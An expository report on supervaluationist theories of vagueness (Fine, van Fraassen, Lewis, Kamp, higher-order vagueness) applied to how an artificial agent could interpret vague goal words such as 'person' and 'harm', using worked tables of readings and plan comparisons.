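# Supervaluationist semantics for an agent's value concepts

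## How an agent's goal can be vague

In decision theory, an agent is any person or machine that acts to achieve a goal. Suppose programmers build a machine agent and give it the goal of avoiding harm to persons. Years later, it encounters a working copy of a human mind running on a computer. The copy holds conversations and remembers a childhood, but it has no body, and six exact duplicates of it are running on nearby computers. Switching the copies off may well harm persons if the copies are persons, but otherwise the goal doesn't apply to them. The programmers never considered such a case, and the way people have used the word "person" so far doesn't settle whether the copies are persons.

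A goal with this kind of gap is vague. According to supervaluationism, a statement containing vague words is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making those words exact. Philosophers developed the theory for words like "bald" and "heap", but "person", "harm" and many other words people use to express their values are vague too. The theory may therefore also be useful to an agent whose goal contains such words.

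### Borderline cases and precisifications

A term is vague if it has borderline cases, things to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, most writers on the subject accept this much. A man 1.8 metres tall is a borderline case of "tall". Measuring him to the millimetre or thinking longer about the word won't settle whether he is tall. A schoolteacher is clearly a person and a brick clearly isn't, but a human embryo at ten weeks is a borderline case, at least for many speakers.

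Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, describes vagueness as a deficiency of meaning and illustrates this with an invented word. A number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. These two rules are the word's whole meaning. So 20 is nice and 5 is not, but no rule covers 13, 14 or 15, and someone can wonder whether 14 is nice without having overlooked anything about the number.

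A precisification is one way of making all the vague terms of a language exact at once. If "nice" is the only vague word in the language, a precisification is just a choice of the smallest nice number, which Fine's two rules allow to be 13, 14, 15 or 16. "20 is nice" is true on all four precisifications. "14 is nice" is true on two and false on the other two. Any statement whose truth varies across precisifications like this is indeterminate.

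Only admissible precisifications matter here, meaning those that respect the clear cases and whatever connections in meaning the terms already have. Making 10 the smallest nice number would be inadmissible, because 10 is clearly not nice. It is less clear whether a precisification can make 13 and 15 nice but not 14. This breaks neither of Fine's rules, and it looks perverse only if we assume that any number greater than a nice number must also be nice, which Fine did not stipulate. There are four admissible precisifications with that assumption and eight without it, so people can disagree about which to admit even in a toy language with one vague word and three borderline cases.

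Moral words can fit the same pattern. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026) point out in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* that practically all moral theories condemn the torture of babies but disagree about "trolley problems", puzzles in which one can save several people by bringing about the death of one. Theories that judge acts by their consequences tend to answer these puzzles differently from theories that judge acts by duties. If each theory supplies an admissible reading of "wrong", then it is true on every reading that torturing babies is wrong, and some verdicts about trolley problems are indeterminate.

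### Ambiguity, generality and ignorance

People call a goal vague for several reasons, not all of which involve borderline cases. Fine distinguishes vagueness from related phenomena by varying the definition of "nice".

If the word instead has two complete definitions as separate senses, "greater than 15" and "greater than 14", it is ambiguous. It now has too much meaning, whereas before it had too little, and the two senses differ only on whether 15 counts. Ambiguity is easier to deal with because speakers can say which sense they had in mind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "child" can mean someone's offspring or someone who is not yet grown up, and a speaker can choose between these. But no speaker can make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it, because that exact concept is not one of the word's senses.

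Ambiguity can still lead to disputes over money. List and colleagues recall a nineteenth-century New York court case in which an inspector of fish oil demanded $75 for inspecting three casks of whale oil. Whales counted as fish in everyday speech but as mammals in zoology. The court used the everyday meaning, so the inspector won. An agent with an ambiguous goal can ask its programmers what they meant, and there will usually be an answer. But if it asks whether they meant to include copied minds, they may not have meant anything either way.

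Now suppose "nice" means only "greater than 15". The word covers infinitely many numbers, but it is perfectly exact. Like "prime number", it is general rather than vague. In everyday English we also call very general statements vague (a "vague promise" is usually one short on detail), which confuses many complaints about badly specified goals. "Do not harm any person" applies to infants, sailors and heads of state, and that generality is not a defect. The goal is a problem only for beings that the meaning of "person" neither includes nor excludes.

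Vagueness is most easily confused with ignorance. Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 17 and 19. Fine's example is the statement that there are infinitely many nice twin primes, where "nice" means exactly "greater than 15". Every word in the statement is precise, but it may be impossible to decide whether it is true. The science journalist 韩 (2026) reported in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* that the best result in September 2026 was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie no more than 186 apart, which is far from the gap of two that the statement requires. Settling the statement would take a proof, and no decision about the meaning of a word would help.

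Vagueness is harder to tell apart from ignorance outside mathematics, because a case can look borderline only because we lack a better test. A mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index, and if she is still in doubt, she can try a weight-for-height chart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a relative borderline case. No possible method of inquiry could settle an absolute borderline case. Charles Sanders Peirce drew much the same distinction in a 1902 dictionary entry, which traced the uncertainty of a vague proposition to the speaker's unsettled habits of language rather than to the interpreter's ignorance.

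Some of the doubt about the copied mind is probably ordinary ignorance. There may be a fact about whether it can suffer that the agent does not know, and further study might reveal it. The vagueness is the doubt that would remain if the agent knew all such facts.

Not everyone accepts that anything would be left unsettled. Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, distinguishes three accounts of where vagueness comes from. On a semantic account, our use of a word doesn't settle whether it applies to certain things. On an epistemic account, every vague word has a sharp boundary that we can't find. On a metaphysical account, the world itself is unsettled. Supervaluationists have mostly worked with the semantic account, which fits the agent's case quite well because the programmers chose a word whose use doesn't settle whether it applies to the copied mind.

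### Cases that nobody foresaw

A word may have no borderline cases in the world its users know. Fine remarks that "bald" would still be vague, in one sense, if every man had either a full head of hair or none, because there could be men in between. Friedrich Waismann described something close to this in 1945, when he called a term "open-textured" if a case could arise that neither its established use nor the facts would decide.

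Several examples in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts 2019) come from technology and science. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the pregnancy, and she normally brought up the child, so the word "mother" needed no rule for cases where different women filled these roles. Then medicine made it possible for one woman to carry another's egg, and asking which of them was the "real" mother turned out to be fruitless. In Waismann's own example, a metal passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation, and the question is whether to call it gold.

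Waismann did not want to call open texture vagueness. He thought that more accurate rules could cure ordinary vagueness but not open texture, because we cannot write a rule for a gap we have not noticed. Shapiro and Roberts take no position on whether open texture is a kind of vagueness. The label matters little here, because once the odd case exists, it is a borderline case like any other. Waismann's pessimism about rules does apply to agents. Programmers could still have written a vague goal even if they had checked the word "person" against everyone they had ever met and found no difficulty.

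Shapiro and Roberts note that a community of speakers can deal with the new case in more than one way. It can decide whether the word applies, let the word develop two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". All of these take time and some agreement, and an agent that has to act soon may have neither.

### The sorites paradox

Vague words also give rise to a very old puzzle, the sorites paradox, which takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. Dougherty sets it in an artificial incubator, where a fertilised human egg grows into a child. At some point we come to give the growing human a higher moral status than a cat. Consider this argument:

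1. If one must destroy either the single-celled egg or a cat, it is permissible to destroy the egg.
2. If it is permissible to destroy the developing human rather than a cat at one moment, it is still permissible a millisecond later.
3. By such steps the egg becomes a three-year-old child.
4. So it is permissible to destroy a three-year-old child rather than a cat.

The conclusion is monstrous, yet each premise has some plausibility and each step of the reasoning looks valid. The second premise seems the natural one to reject, but hardly anyone believes what rejecting it apparently implies, which is that a single millisecond, out of more than a hundred billion, makes the difference between permissible and impermissible killing.

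The same kind of puzzle arises in cases that have nothing to do with embryos or ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists what such a puzzle needs: an ordered series of cases, very small differences between neighbours, and a word that is true of the case at one end and false of the one at the other. The embryo argument also runs backwards. If we start from the child and subtract a millisecond at a time, we conclude that the single cell has the child's moral status.

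This problem affects how an agent acts. If its programmers write the second premise into it as a rule, it will either treat single cells as it treats children or fail to protect children at all, depending on which case it starts from. If they give it a sharp cut-off instead, it will protect one embryo and sacrifice another that is a millisecond younger, and the programmers will have no good reason for drawing the line there.

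Vagueness can also arise without tiny steps, when something has only some of the features that usually occur together. Dougherty imagines a man called Jones, who has some of the capacities we expect of a morally responsible person (such as rationality and self-governance) but lacks others. Jones is a borderline case for this reason, and the copied mind is a borderline person for much the same reason, since it has the memories and the conversation but not the body.

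### Goals, models and the two questions

Researchers who study artificial agents usually express a goal as a utility function, which assigns each state or outcome a number for how good it is according to the goal. In the simplest version for the agent in the example, the utility of an outcome is minus the number of persons harmed. Suppose the agent has three plans. Plan A switches off all seven copies. Plan B leaves the copies running and injures one technician, and plan C leaves them running and injures two.

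| Reading of "person" | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy is a person | −7 | −1 | −2 |
| Exact duplicates together make one person | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Only beings with human bodies are persons | 0 | −1 | −2 |

So the programmers gave the agent words rather than a utility function, and each way of making the words exact gives a different utility function. Plan B beats plan C on every reading, so the agent can safely rank B above C. Whether B beats A depends entirely on what counts as a person.

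An agent's utility function applies to the states and entities in its model of the world, which make up its ontology. These might be rooms, coins and people for a household robot, or particles and fields for a machine that has learned physics. If the agent replaces its ontology with a better one, its goal may no longer be well defined, because the entities it was about are missing from the new model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. *Ontological crisis in humans* illustrates it with a robot that collects spare change and crashes when a prankster swaps its model of everyday objects for one based on particle physics.

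The old goal may also fit the new model in several ways, which is less obvious than a crash. *Ontology identification* gives the example of chimpanzees. An agent that has always treated people as indivisible units learns that minds depend on brain regions and particular abilities, and it has to restate "person" in those terms. Chimpanzees have many of the same parts, but a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Any exact restatement will either include or exclude them, and the old concept may not determine which.

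The rest of this report is about two questions. The first is what a goal stated in vague words requires of an agent when its readings diverge. When all the readings agree, supervaluationism gives a plain answer. It classifies a statement on which they disagree as neither true nor false, but the agent must still do something, even if that is only to wait. In *Nonperson predicate*, Yudkowsky proposes one cautious policy for keeping an AI from creating and deleting persons inside its own computations. The AI would run a test that can return only "Don't know" or "Definitely not a person". The test may return "Don't know" for many things that are not persons, but it must never return "Definitely not a person" for something that is one.

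The other question is who or what decides which readings count. The agent's choice between plans A and B may depend on whether "only beings with human bodies" belongs in the table above. To ask its programmers, the agent must first find a place for the term "programmer" in its new model, as *Ontology identification* points out. If the goal describes programmers as things made of carbon atoms and the new model contains only quantum fields, the agent has to work out which parts of the new model correspond to its programmers.

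## Super-truth and penumbral connections, 1966 to 1975

To compare plans A, B and C, the agent has to check each comparison against every reading of "person". Between 1966 and 1975, logicians developed a general method for such checks, starting from a problem unrelated to vagueness.

### Names without bearers

"Pegasus has a white hind leg" has a subject term that refers to nothing, and P. F. Strawson had argued in 1950 that such a statement can be neither true nor false. In *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic*, van Fraassen (1966) argued that a language with such gaps does not need an unusual logic, perhaps one with a third truth value, although logicians had tended to assume that it did.

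Van Fraassen's method starts with a model, which is a collection of things together with a record of which predicates apply to which of them. The model settles every simple statement whose names all refer to something. It leaves gaps for the others, and he fills these in every possible way. Each way of filling them gives a classical valuation, which makes every statement true or false and follows the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". The supervaluation counts a statement as true if all the classical valuations make it true, and as false if they all make it false. It gives the remaining statements no value.

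Suppose a language has one predicate, F, and two names. The name "a" refers to something, "b" refers to nothing, and everything in the model is F. There are two classical valuations:

| Statement | Valuation 1 | Valuation 2 | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is F | true | true | true |
| b is F | true | false | no value |
| b is not F | false | true | no value |
| b is F or b is not F | true | true | true |
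| Everything is F | true | true | true |
| If everything is F, then b is F | true | false | no value |

The statement "b is F or b is not F" is true even when neither half is true. Van Fraassen showed that the statements true on every classical valuation in every model are exactly those true on every supervaluation, so allowing truth-value gaps doesn't eliminate any logical truths.

Van Fraassen put no restrictions on how to assign truth values to simple statements that lack them. A valuation can therefore make both "Pegasus is red all over" and "Pegasus is pink all over" true, even if nothing in the model is both colours. This is probably acceptable for things that don't exist, but it would cause serious problems for vague words.

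### Boundaries that nobody has drawn

Extending supervaluations from names without bearers to vague words without sharp boundaries requires only a small change, and several people made it independently. Bennett and Gomez Alvarez (*Vagueness in Predicates and Objects*, 2023) trace the idea of analysing a vague word through several precise senses back to Mehlberg's *The Reach of Science* (1958).

David Lewis gave a very simple version in *General Semantics* (1970). He supposes that "cool" and "warm" are the only vague words in English. A "delineation" is a boundary temperature, with things at or below it counted as cool and things above it as warm. Said of a lukewarm cup, "This is cool" is true at some delineations and false at others, but "This is cool or warm, but not both" is true at all of them.

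Lewis also considered giving statements degrees of truth by measuring the share of delineations at which they are true. Suppose "The cup is cool" and "The cup is warm" are each true to degree 0.5. Then "The cup is cool or the cup is cool" is also true to degree 0.5, but "The cup is cool or the cup is warm" is true to degree 1. So the degree of a compound statement doesn't depend only on the degrees of its parts.

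Hans Kamp developed a similar theory in *Two Theories about Adjectives* (1975), which Kennedy (2006) summarises in *Partial Models, Supervaluation and Degrees of Truth*. Kamp starts from a partial model, in which a word like "clever" applies to some people, does not apply to others, and is undecided for the rest. A completion decides all the remaining cases. Smith is cleverer than Jones if Smith is clever on every completion where Jones is clever, and on at least one where Jones is not.

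Kamp preferred the definition that uses every completion to one based on degrees of truth, on which Smith is cleverer than Jones if "Smith is clever" is true on a larger share of completions than "Jones is clever". If Smith is much better at mathematical problems but Jones is more quick-witted, Smith's large lead in mathematics could give "Smith is clever" the higher degree of truth. Smith would then be cleverer overall, which Kamp thought was the wrong result. An agent comparing two outcomes faces the same choice between requiring agreement on every reading and going by the larger share of readings.

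According to Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, these authors did not all mean the same thing by making a language precise. Van Fraassen filled in truth values statement by statement. Kamp and Fine sharpened the interpretation of a single language, while Lewis, in a 1975 paper, described a cluster of precise languages with more or less the same sentences. These differences have little effect on which ordinary statements come out true, but they matter once the language contains a word such as "determinately".

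### The blob between pink and red

Fine gave the fullest account in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Kit Fine*, philosophers widely regard the paper as the classic source for supervaluationism about vagueness, although Fine has since given up the view.

The paper begins with the obvious alternative of adding a third value, "indefinite", to true and false and extending the usual truth tables to cover it. Under strict tables, one indefinite part makes the whole compound indefinite, while under more generous ones "A and B" is false whenever A is false, even if B is indefinite. Fine's objection applies to both kinds.

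Imagine a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. It is also a borderline case of "small". The statements "The blob is pink", "The blob is red" and "The blob is small" are all indefinite. Now join them in pairs:

| Statement | Value of each half | Value of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| The blob is pink and the blob is pink | indefinite | indefinite |
| The blob is pink and small | indefinite | indefinite |
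| The blob is pink and red | indefinite | false |
| The blob is pink and not pink | indefinite | false |

A truth table has only one entry for "indefinite and indefinite", so no table can give all four of these results. "Or" has the same problem. "The blob is pink or the blob is pink" is indefinite, but "The blob is pink or red" is true if those are the only two colours in the range. Fine also gives an example with "all". When several pretenders claim a throne, it may be indefinite of each whether he is the rightful monarch, but "All the pretenders are the rightful monarch" is plainly false.

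Adding more truth values doesn't avoid the problem, because the argument works against any theory on which joining two indefinite statements with "and" always gives an indefinite one. Fine counts many theories of degrees of truth among these. Kamp made much the same point, which Linglib's *Kamp (1975): Two Theories about Adjectives* states as an impossibility result. If a borderline statement A and its negation have the same middle value, no truth table for "and" can both give "A and A" the value of A and make "A and not A" false.

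A defender of three-valued logic could concede that "The blob is pink and red" is indefinite. But the same truth table would also make "The blob is pink and not pink" indefinite, which is much harder to accept.

### Specification spaces and super-truth

For Fine, "pink and red" is false of the blob while "pink and small" is only indefinite, because we could sharpen our words to make the blob clearly pink and clearly small, but not clearly pink and clearly red. The truth of a vague statement therefore depends on how people could make its words more exact, as well as on how those words apply now.

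Fine defines a specification as an assignment of true, false or indefinite to every simple statement in the language. A complete specification leaves nothing indefinite, so it corresponds to a precisification. One specification extends another if it keeps all the other's definite values, and it may settle others. A specification space is a set of specifications ordered by extension.

The toy word "nice" has a small specification space, whose starting point leaves 13, 14 and 15 undecided. One extension counts 15 as nice and leaves the other two open. A further extension also counts 13 as not nice, and deciding whether 14 is nice then completes the specification.

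Fine places three conditions on such spaces and on truth within them. Fidelity means statements have classical truth values at complete specifications. Stability means a statement that is true or false at one specification keeps that value at every extension of it. Completeability means every specification has a complete extension in the space.

People have to decide how their words apply to new cases, and Fine wanted stability so that they could do this without withdrawing what they had truly said before. For example, a community that decides whether a woman who carries another woman's egg is a mother should not have to revise its old records about mothers.

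In Fine's theory, a statement is true at a specification if and only if it is true at all the complete specifications that extend it. It is true without qualification, which Fine calls super-truth, if it is true at every complete and admissible specification. It is super-false if it is false at all of them, and indeterminate otherwise.

Other definitions of truth also satisfy the three conditions. Fine discusses one that borrows from intuitionistic logic, on which "A or B" is true only where A is already true or B is already true. It correctly makes "The blob is pink and red" false, but it leaves "The blob is pink or red" indefinite. To exclude such definitions, Fine adds a fourth condition, resolution, which requires an indefinite statement to have at least one extension that makes it true and at least one that makes it false.

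Super-truth is the only account of truth that meets all four conditions. Suppose a statement is true at every complete extension of some specification but indefinite at the specification itself. By resolution, the statement is false at some extension. By completeability, that extension has a complete extension, and by stability the statement is still false there. This contradicts the supposition, because that complete extension also extends the original specification. The statement cannot be false at the original specification either, because by stability it would then be false at every complete extension. So it is true there. Conversely, stability guarantees that whatever is true at a specification is true at all its complete extensions.

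Completeability is open to doubt, since it's not obvious that anyone could make a word like "game" perfectly exact. Fine shows that a slightly different form of the theory works without completeability, if we count a statement as true when its truth is inevitable as the sharpening goes on. Varzi mentions that we could also ease the worry by sharpening only the words in the statements under discussion. That would suit an agent making a decision, because it could sharpen "person" and "harm" and leave "game" alone.

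Fine also considers the objection that nobody could keep all the precisifications in mind. He replies that we can understand a whole range without listing its members, as we understand the possible boundaries of "red" by thinking of a sliding scale of shades. He compares an ambiguous statement to several pictures laid on top of one another, and a vague one to "an unfinished picture, with marginal notes for completion".

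Super-truth preserves classical logic for ordinary statements. Fine keeps the principle that "A or not A" is always true but gives up the principle that every statement is either true or false. Suppose John has gone to the river bank to fish, and we don't say which kind of bank we mean. "John went to the bank or he did not go to the bank" is true in both senses of "bank". But "John went to the bank" is false in the financial sense, and "John did not go to the bank" is false in the river sense, so neither half is true in both senses.

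Supervaluationist semantics lets an agent reason by cases about a being that is a borderline case of a person. If a plan is acceptable supposing the being is a person, and also acceptable supposing it is not, the agent can conclude that the plan is acceptable without finding out which supposition is right.

### Connections within and between words

Which statements are super-true depends on which precisifications are admissible. An admissible precisification must agree with the clear cases and respect what Fine calls penumbral connections, which are logical relations among borderline statements. A word's penumbra is its range of borderline cases.

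Some connections are internal to a single word. If we count Herbert as bald, we must also count the man with fewer hairs as bald. The assumption about greater numbers that halved the precisifications of "nice" is another internal connection. In the case of the seven running copies of the human mind, an internal connection rules out most precisifications. If we could classify each copy separately as a person or not, there would be 128 ways to do it. But the copies are exact duplicates, so it would make no sense to call the third a person but not the fifth. Only two ways remain, since either all the copies are persons or none are.

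External connections hold between different words. If we count the blob as red, we cannot also count it as pink. Neither word has a fixed boundary, but wherever we draw the one, the other has to move with it. (Fine also lists "if sociology is to be a science, then so is psychology" as external, though it involves only the word "science" and looks internal by his own definition.)

Fodor and Lepore, in *What Can't Be Evaluated, Can't Be Evaluated*, explain why the theory needs these restrictions. Nothing can be both red and pink because of what the words mean, so a precisification that let the two overlap would change the meanings of the words rather than make them more exact. They also argue that this requirement to preserve meaning rules out precisifications altogether, but their reason for penumbral connections doesn't depend on that argument.

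Bennett and Gomez Alvarez use precisifications in standpoint logic, a formal language for reasoning with several points of view at once. Each precisification makes all the words exact together in a coherent way, and a standpoint is a set of precisifications that fit one point of view. If doctors and lawyers use "person" somewhat differently, each group can have its own set.

### The answer to the sorites

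In Fine's version of the sorites, the second premise is that if a man with n hairs is bald, so is a man with n + 1 hairs, and the conclusion is that a man with a million hairs is bald.

Every precisification of "bald" has a sharp cutoff, which may fall between 4,000 and 4,001 hairs on one and between 9,000 and 9,001 on another. The premise about one more hair is false at each of these cutoffs, so it is false on every precisification. It is therefore super-false, and the argument is unsound.

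Whatever we think of super-truth, we have good reason to distrust such premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits George Boolos with observing that they have absurd consequences. For example, if anyone who is a child on one day is still a child on the next, and a one-day-old is a child, then so is a 36,500-day-old.

On Fine's view, "bald" can still be vague even though denying the premise seems to require a sharp boundary. "For some number n, a man with n hairs is bald and a man with n + 1 hairs is not" is super-true, but it is not super-true of any particular number, because the number that makes it true changes from one precisification to the next.

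Fine offers two reasons why the false premise tempts us. One is this shifting. The other is that any particular boundary looks arbitrary, which can also happen without vagueness. For example, some straw breaks the camel's back, although it is hard to believe of any given straw that it will. Kennedy isn't sure about this explanation and wonders whether the very existence of a boundary seems arbitrary. I think Kennedy's doubt has some force in the case of the embryo, where it is odd that a millisecond could matter at all, and not just that we can't say which one.

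On this theory, programmers writing the agent's rules should leave out the premise that one more millisecond never makes a difference, because it is false on every admissible reading. They also don't have to choose a cut-off. The agent can treat the single cell and the three-year-old as settled cases, and record that the readings disagree about some stages in between.

### Four beings and one vague word

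A small example shows how this affects choices. Four beings, p, q, r and s, run from most to least developed. Clearly p is a person and s is not, while q and r are borderline. Suppose the word "person" carries an internal connection, so that if one of these beings is a person, every more developed one is too. Then there are three admissible readings of "person", which apply it to p alone, to p and q, or to p, q and r.

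| Statement | {p} | {p, q} | {p, q, r} | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q is a person | false | true | true | indeterminate |
| r is a person | false | false | true | indeterminate |
| r is a person and q is not | false | false | false | super-false |
| q is a person and r is not | false | true | false | indeterminate |
| Some being is a person and the next one down is not | true | true | true | super-true |

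Both "and" statements join two indeterminate halves, but one statement is super-false and the other is indeterminate. The blob example has the same pattern, but with two words instead of one. The last row is a sorites with only four steps. Every reading has a boundary, but it falls after p on the first reading, after q on the second and after r on the third.

Suppose the agent must choose among four acts, each of which hurts at least one of these beings in a way that everyone would call harm. It scores each act by the number of persons harmed, and a lower score is better.

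| Act | {p} | {p, q} | {p, q, r} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm r | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Harm q | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm q and r | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Harm p | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Harming r is at least as good as harming q on every reading, and better on the middle one. If the agent has to harm one of the two, it can choose r without first deciding what a person is. The readings settle five of the six comparisons in this way. The exception is the choice between harming p and harming both q and r. Harming q and r is better if only p is a person, harming p is better if p, q and r all are, and the two acts are equally bad on the middle reading.

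If we drop the connection and admit a reading on which p and r are persons but q is not, harming r scores 1 and harming q scores 0 on that reading. Harming r is then no longer at least as good as harming q on every reading, so the agent loses its verdict about q and r. The other four settled comparisons survive. The connection excludes only this reading, which is all that prevents a clear choice between the two borderline beings.

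The example is tidy because the beings differ along one scale. Kamp's case of Smith and Jones suggests that real cases may involve several. Suppose q reasons better than r, but r feels pain more keenly. It would then be unclear which is more developed in the sense relevant to "person", and a reading that counts p and r as persons, but not q, might be admissible. The agent would rightly lose its easy verdict, which depended on an ordering that the facts no longer supported.

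### When "harm" varies as well

"Harm" is vague too, though so far it has had a fixed meaning. On a narrow reading, an act harms a being only by reducing its felt welfare, for instance by causing it pain. On a wide reading, an act also harms a being by taking away a future it would have had. Three readings of "person" and two of "harm" give six joint readings.

The six joint readings may not all be admissible. Suppose that r, like an early embryo, can count as a person only because of the future ahead of it. Then it would be incoherent to count r as a person for that reason but deny that losing its future harms it. So the wide reading of "person" requires the wide reading of "harm". This external connection rules out one joint reading and leaves five.

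Two new acts illustrate the difference this makes. One causes r a brief pain but leaves its future intact, and the other ends r's life painlessly. (We have to suppose that r can feel some pain, though that is not what would make it a person.) The table again gives the number of persons harmed.

| Persons | What counts as harm | Brief pain to r | Painless end to r's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | lost welfare only | 0 | 0 |
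| p | lost future too | 0 | 0 |
| p, q | lost welfare only | 0 | 0 |
| p, q | lost future too | 0 | 0 |
| p, q, r | lost welfare only (inadmissible) | 1 | 0 |
| p, q, r | lost future too | 1 | 1 |

If the agent uses all six readings, ending r's life is never worse than causing it a brief pain, and on one reading it is better. An agent that prefers acts which are never worse and sometimes better would therefore kill r. Once it removes the incoherent reading, the two acts score the same on every remaining reading, so it no longer has this reason to kill r. The scores still don't favour sparing r, because they depend only on how many persons are harmed, not on how badly.

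An agent that sharpened each word separately and then tried every combination would miss this connection. Bennett and Gomez Alvarez point out that an admissible precisification makes the whole vocabulary exact while keeping related words coherent. The programmers must still get the connection right. If r's capacity for pain could also be a reason to count it as a person, the excluded reading would be coherent and would have to go back in the table. The agent would then again have a reason to kill r rather than hurt it.

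## Vagueness about which readings are admissible, from 1975

In the last example, the agent had a reason to kill r only if one doubtful reading of "person" and "harm" was admissible. The programmers might know everything about r and still be unable to say whether that reading is admissible, because "admissible" may be vague in the same way as "person". If it is, some readings are borderline admissible, and it can be unclear which comparisons the admissible readings settle. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

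### Borderline cases of borderline cases

Supervaluationists use an operator, D, meaning "determinately", to describe the problem. The statement DA is true if A is true on every admissible precisification, and false otherwise. So q is a borderline person if it is neither determinately a person nor determinately not a person.

D can also apply to a statement that already contains D. Suppose q is so well developed that it is unclear whether q is clearly a person or a borderline case. If A is "q is a person", then neither DDA nor D(not DA) is true, so q is a borderline case of a borderline case.

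Nothing like this can happen if the set of admissible precisifications is exact. Take the three readings of "person" from the last section, {p}, {p, q} and {p, q, r}. "q is a person" is false on the first reading, so "q is determinately a person" is false, whichever of the three readings we happen to use. In an exact set, DA always has the same value on every reading. Two principles follow, which logicians call axioms 4 and 5:

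- Axiom 4: if DA, then DDA.
- Axiom 5: if not DA, then D(not DA).

Fine points out that the logic of D is then S5, a system best known as a logic of "necessarily". Fine's example is a version of "bald" whose borderline cases are exactly the people with 40 to 60 hairs. "It is indefinite whether Herbert is bald" then amounts to "Herbert has between 40 and 60 hairs", which is exact even though "bald" is not.

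An engineer can sometimes stipulate an exact range like this. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* (Halpern 2004) describes a robot that tastes coffee with an unreliable sensor. In the model, a cup is definitely sweet if it counts as sweet in every internal state the robot might be in, given the amount of sugar in the cup. The model lists those states exactly, so its logic of "definitely" is close to S5.

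Nobody has listed the admissible readings of "person". It is hard to believe that a single millisecond in the incubator turns a non-person into a person, and about as hard to believe that one turns a clear non-person into a borderline case. Kit Fine thought that most, and perhaps all, vague words in natural language have higher-order vagueness.

Some philosophers reject higher-order vagueness. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, argues that it comes from misunderstanding ordinary vagueness, and Sayball (2009), in *Supervaluationism, Penumbral Connections, and the Nature of Higher-Order Vagueness*, calls it an artifact of the way philosophers analyse language. Varzi knows of only one argument that vagueness entails higher-order vagueness, Dominic Hyde's, and finds it circular because it relies on a proof that "vague" is itself vague, which assumes that "small" has higher-order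 vagueness. Most of the case for higher-order vagueness therefore rests on examples like the incubator, where a sharp line around the borderline cases looks no better than a sharp line around the persons.

### Fine's boundaries

Fine represents higher-order vagueness with an infinite sequence he calls a boundary. The first term is a precisification, which is one way of making the language exact. Because the language is vague, other precisifications were possible, so the second term is a set of precisifications counted as admissible. If it is vague which precisifications are admissible, other sets were possible too, so the third term is a set of such sets counted as admissible, and so on without end. Each term must be a member of the next.

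A boundary b₀, b₁, b₂, … admits a boundary c₀, c₁, c₂, … if c₀ is a member of b₁, c₁ is a member of b₂, and so on. A statement without D is true at a boundary b₀, b₁, b₂, … if it is true on the precisification b₀. DA is true at a boundary if A is true at every boundary admitted by that one. A statement is true without qualification if it is true at all admissible boundaries.

In the example of the four beings, suppose {p} and {p, q} are clearly admissible readings of "person", but it is vague whether {p, q, r} is. The admissible set is then either a narrow set with the first two readings or a wide set with all three. If there is no further vagueness about which sets are candidates, this gives five boundaries.

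Harming q and r is worse than harming p on only one of the three readings, {p, q, r}, so the comparison is unsettled. Let A be "harming q and r is at least as good as harming p".

| Reading | Admissible set | A | DA | DDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p} | narrow | true | true | false |
| {p, q} | narrow | true | true | false |
| {p} | wide | true | false | false |
| {p, q} | wide | true | false | false |
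| {p, q, r} | wide | false | false | false |

Harming q and r is determinately at least as good as harming p if the narrow set is right, but not if the wide set is. Since it is vague which set is right, it is indeterminate whether the comparison holds determinately.

The table also shows which principles of S5 fail. In the first row DA is true and DDA is false, which contradicts axiom 4. In the third row DA is false, so "not DA" is true. But that row admits the first row, where DA is true, so "D(not DA)" is false in the third row, which contradicts axiom 5.

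S5 also contains the principle B, that if A is true, then it is determinate that A is not determinately false. B fails for "r is a person". The statement is true in the last row, but that row admits the first one, where r is determinately not a person.

"If DA, then A" still holds, because every boundary admits itself. Fine identifies the remaining logic as the modal system T. Axiom 4 would return if admission were transitive, meaning that if one boundary admits a second and the second admits a third, the first also admits the third. In the table, the first row admits the third and the third admits the fifth, but the first does not admit the fifth. In *On Supervaluations, Meaning and Consequence*, Jones credits Timothy Williamson with the general point that admissibility should not be transitive if the semantics is to allow higher-order vagueness.

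### Adding doubtful readings

An agent that is unsure whether to admit a reading might include it as a precaution. For statements without D, including it can remove super-truths but not add them. The truth of such a statement on one reading doesn't depend on which others are admissible, so if it is true on every reading in a set, it is also true on every reading in any part of that set. The same holds for super-falsehoods. In the example, the narrow set settles all six comparisons between the acts, and adding {p, q, r} leaves five settled.

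The result doesn't extend to statements that contain D. For example, "r is a borderline person" is false on the narrow set, where r is clearly not a person, but true on the wide one.

This limit matters for an agent that prefers acts which are never worse and sometimes better, because whether an act is "sometimes better" depends on the whole set of readings. In the last section, the incoherent reading gave the agent a reason to kill r by removing the super-truth that causing r a brief pain was at least as good as killing it. Only the opposite comparison was still super-true. Admitting every doubtful reading is therefore not always cautious.

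Fine considers a similar policy, under which the theorist calls a statement true only if it is true on every precisification in at least one of the boundaries. This treats every doubtful borderline case as a clear borderline case, so truth has an exact extent. In the example, this means choosing the wide set.

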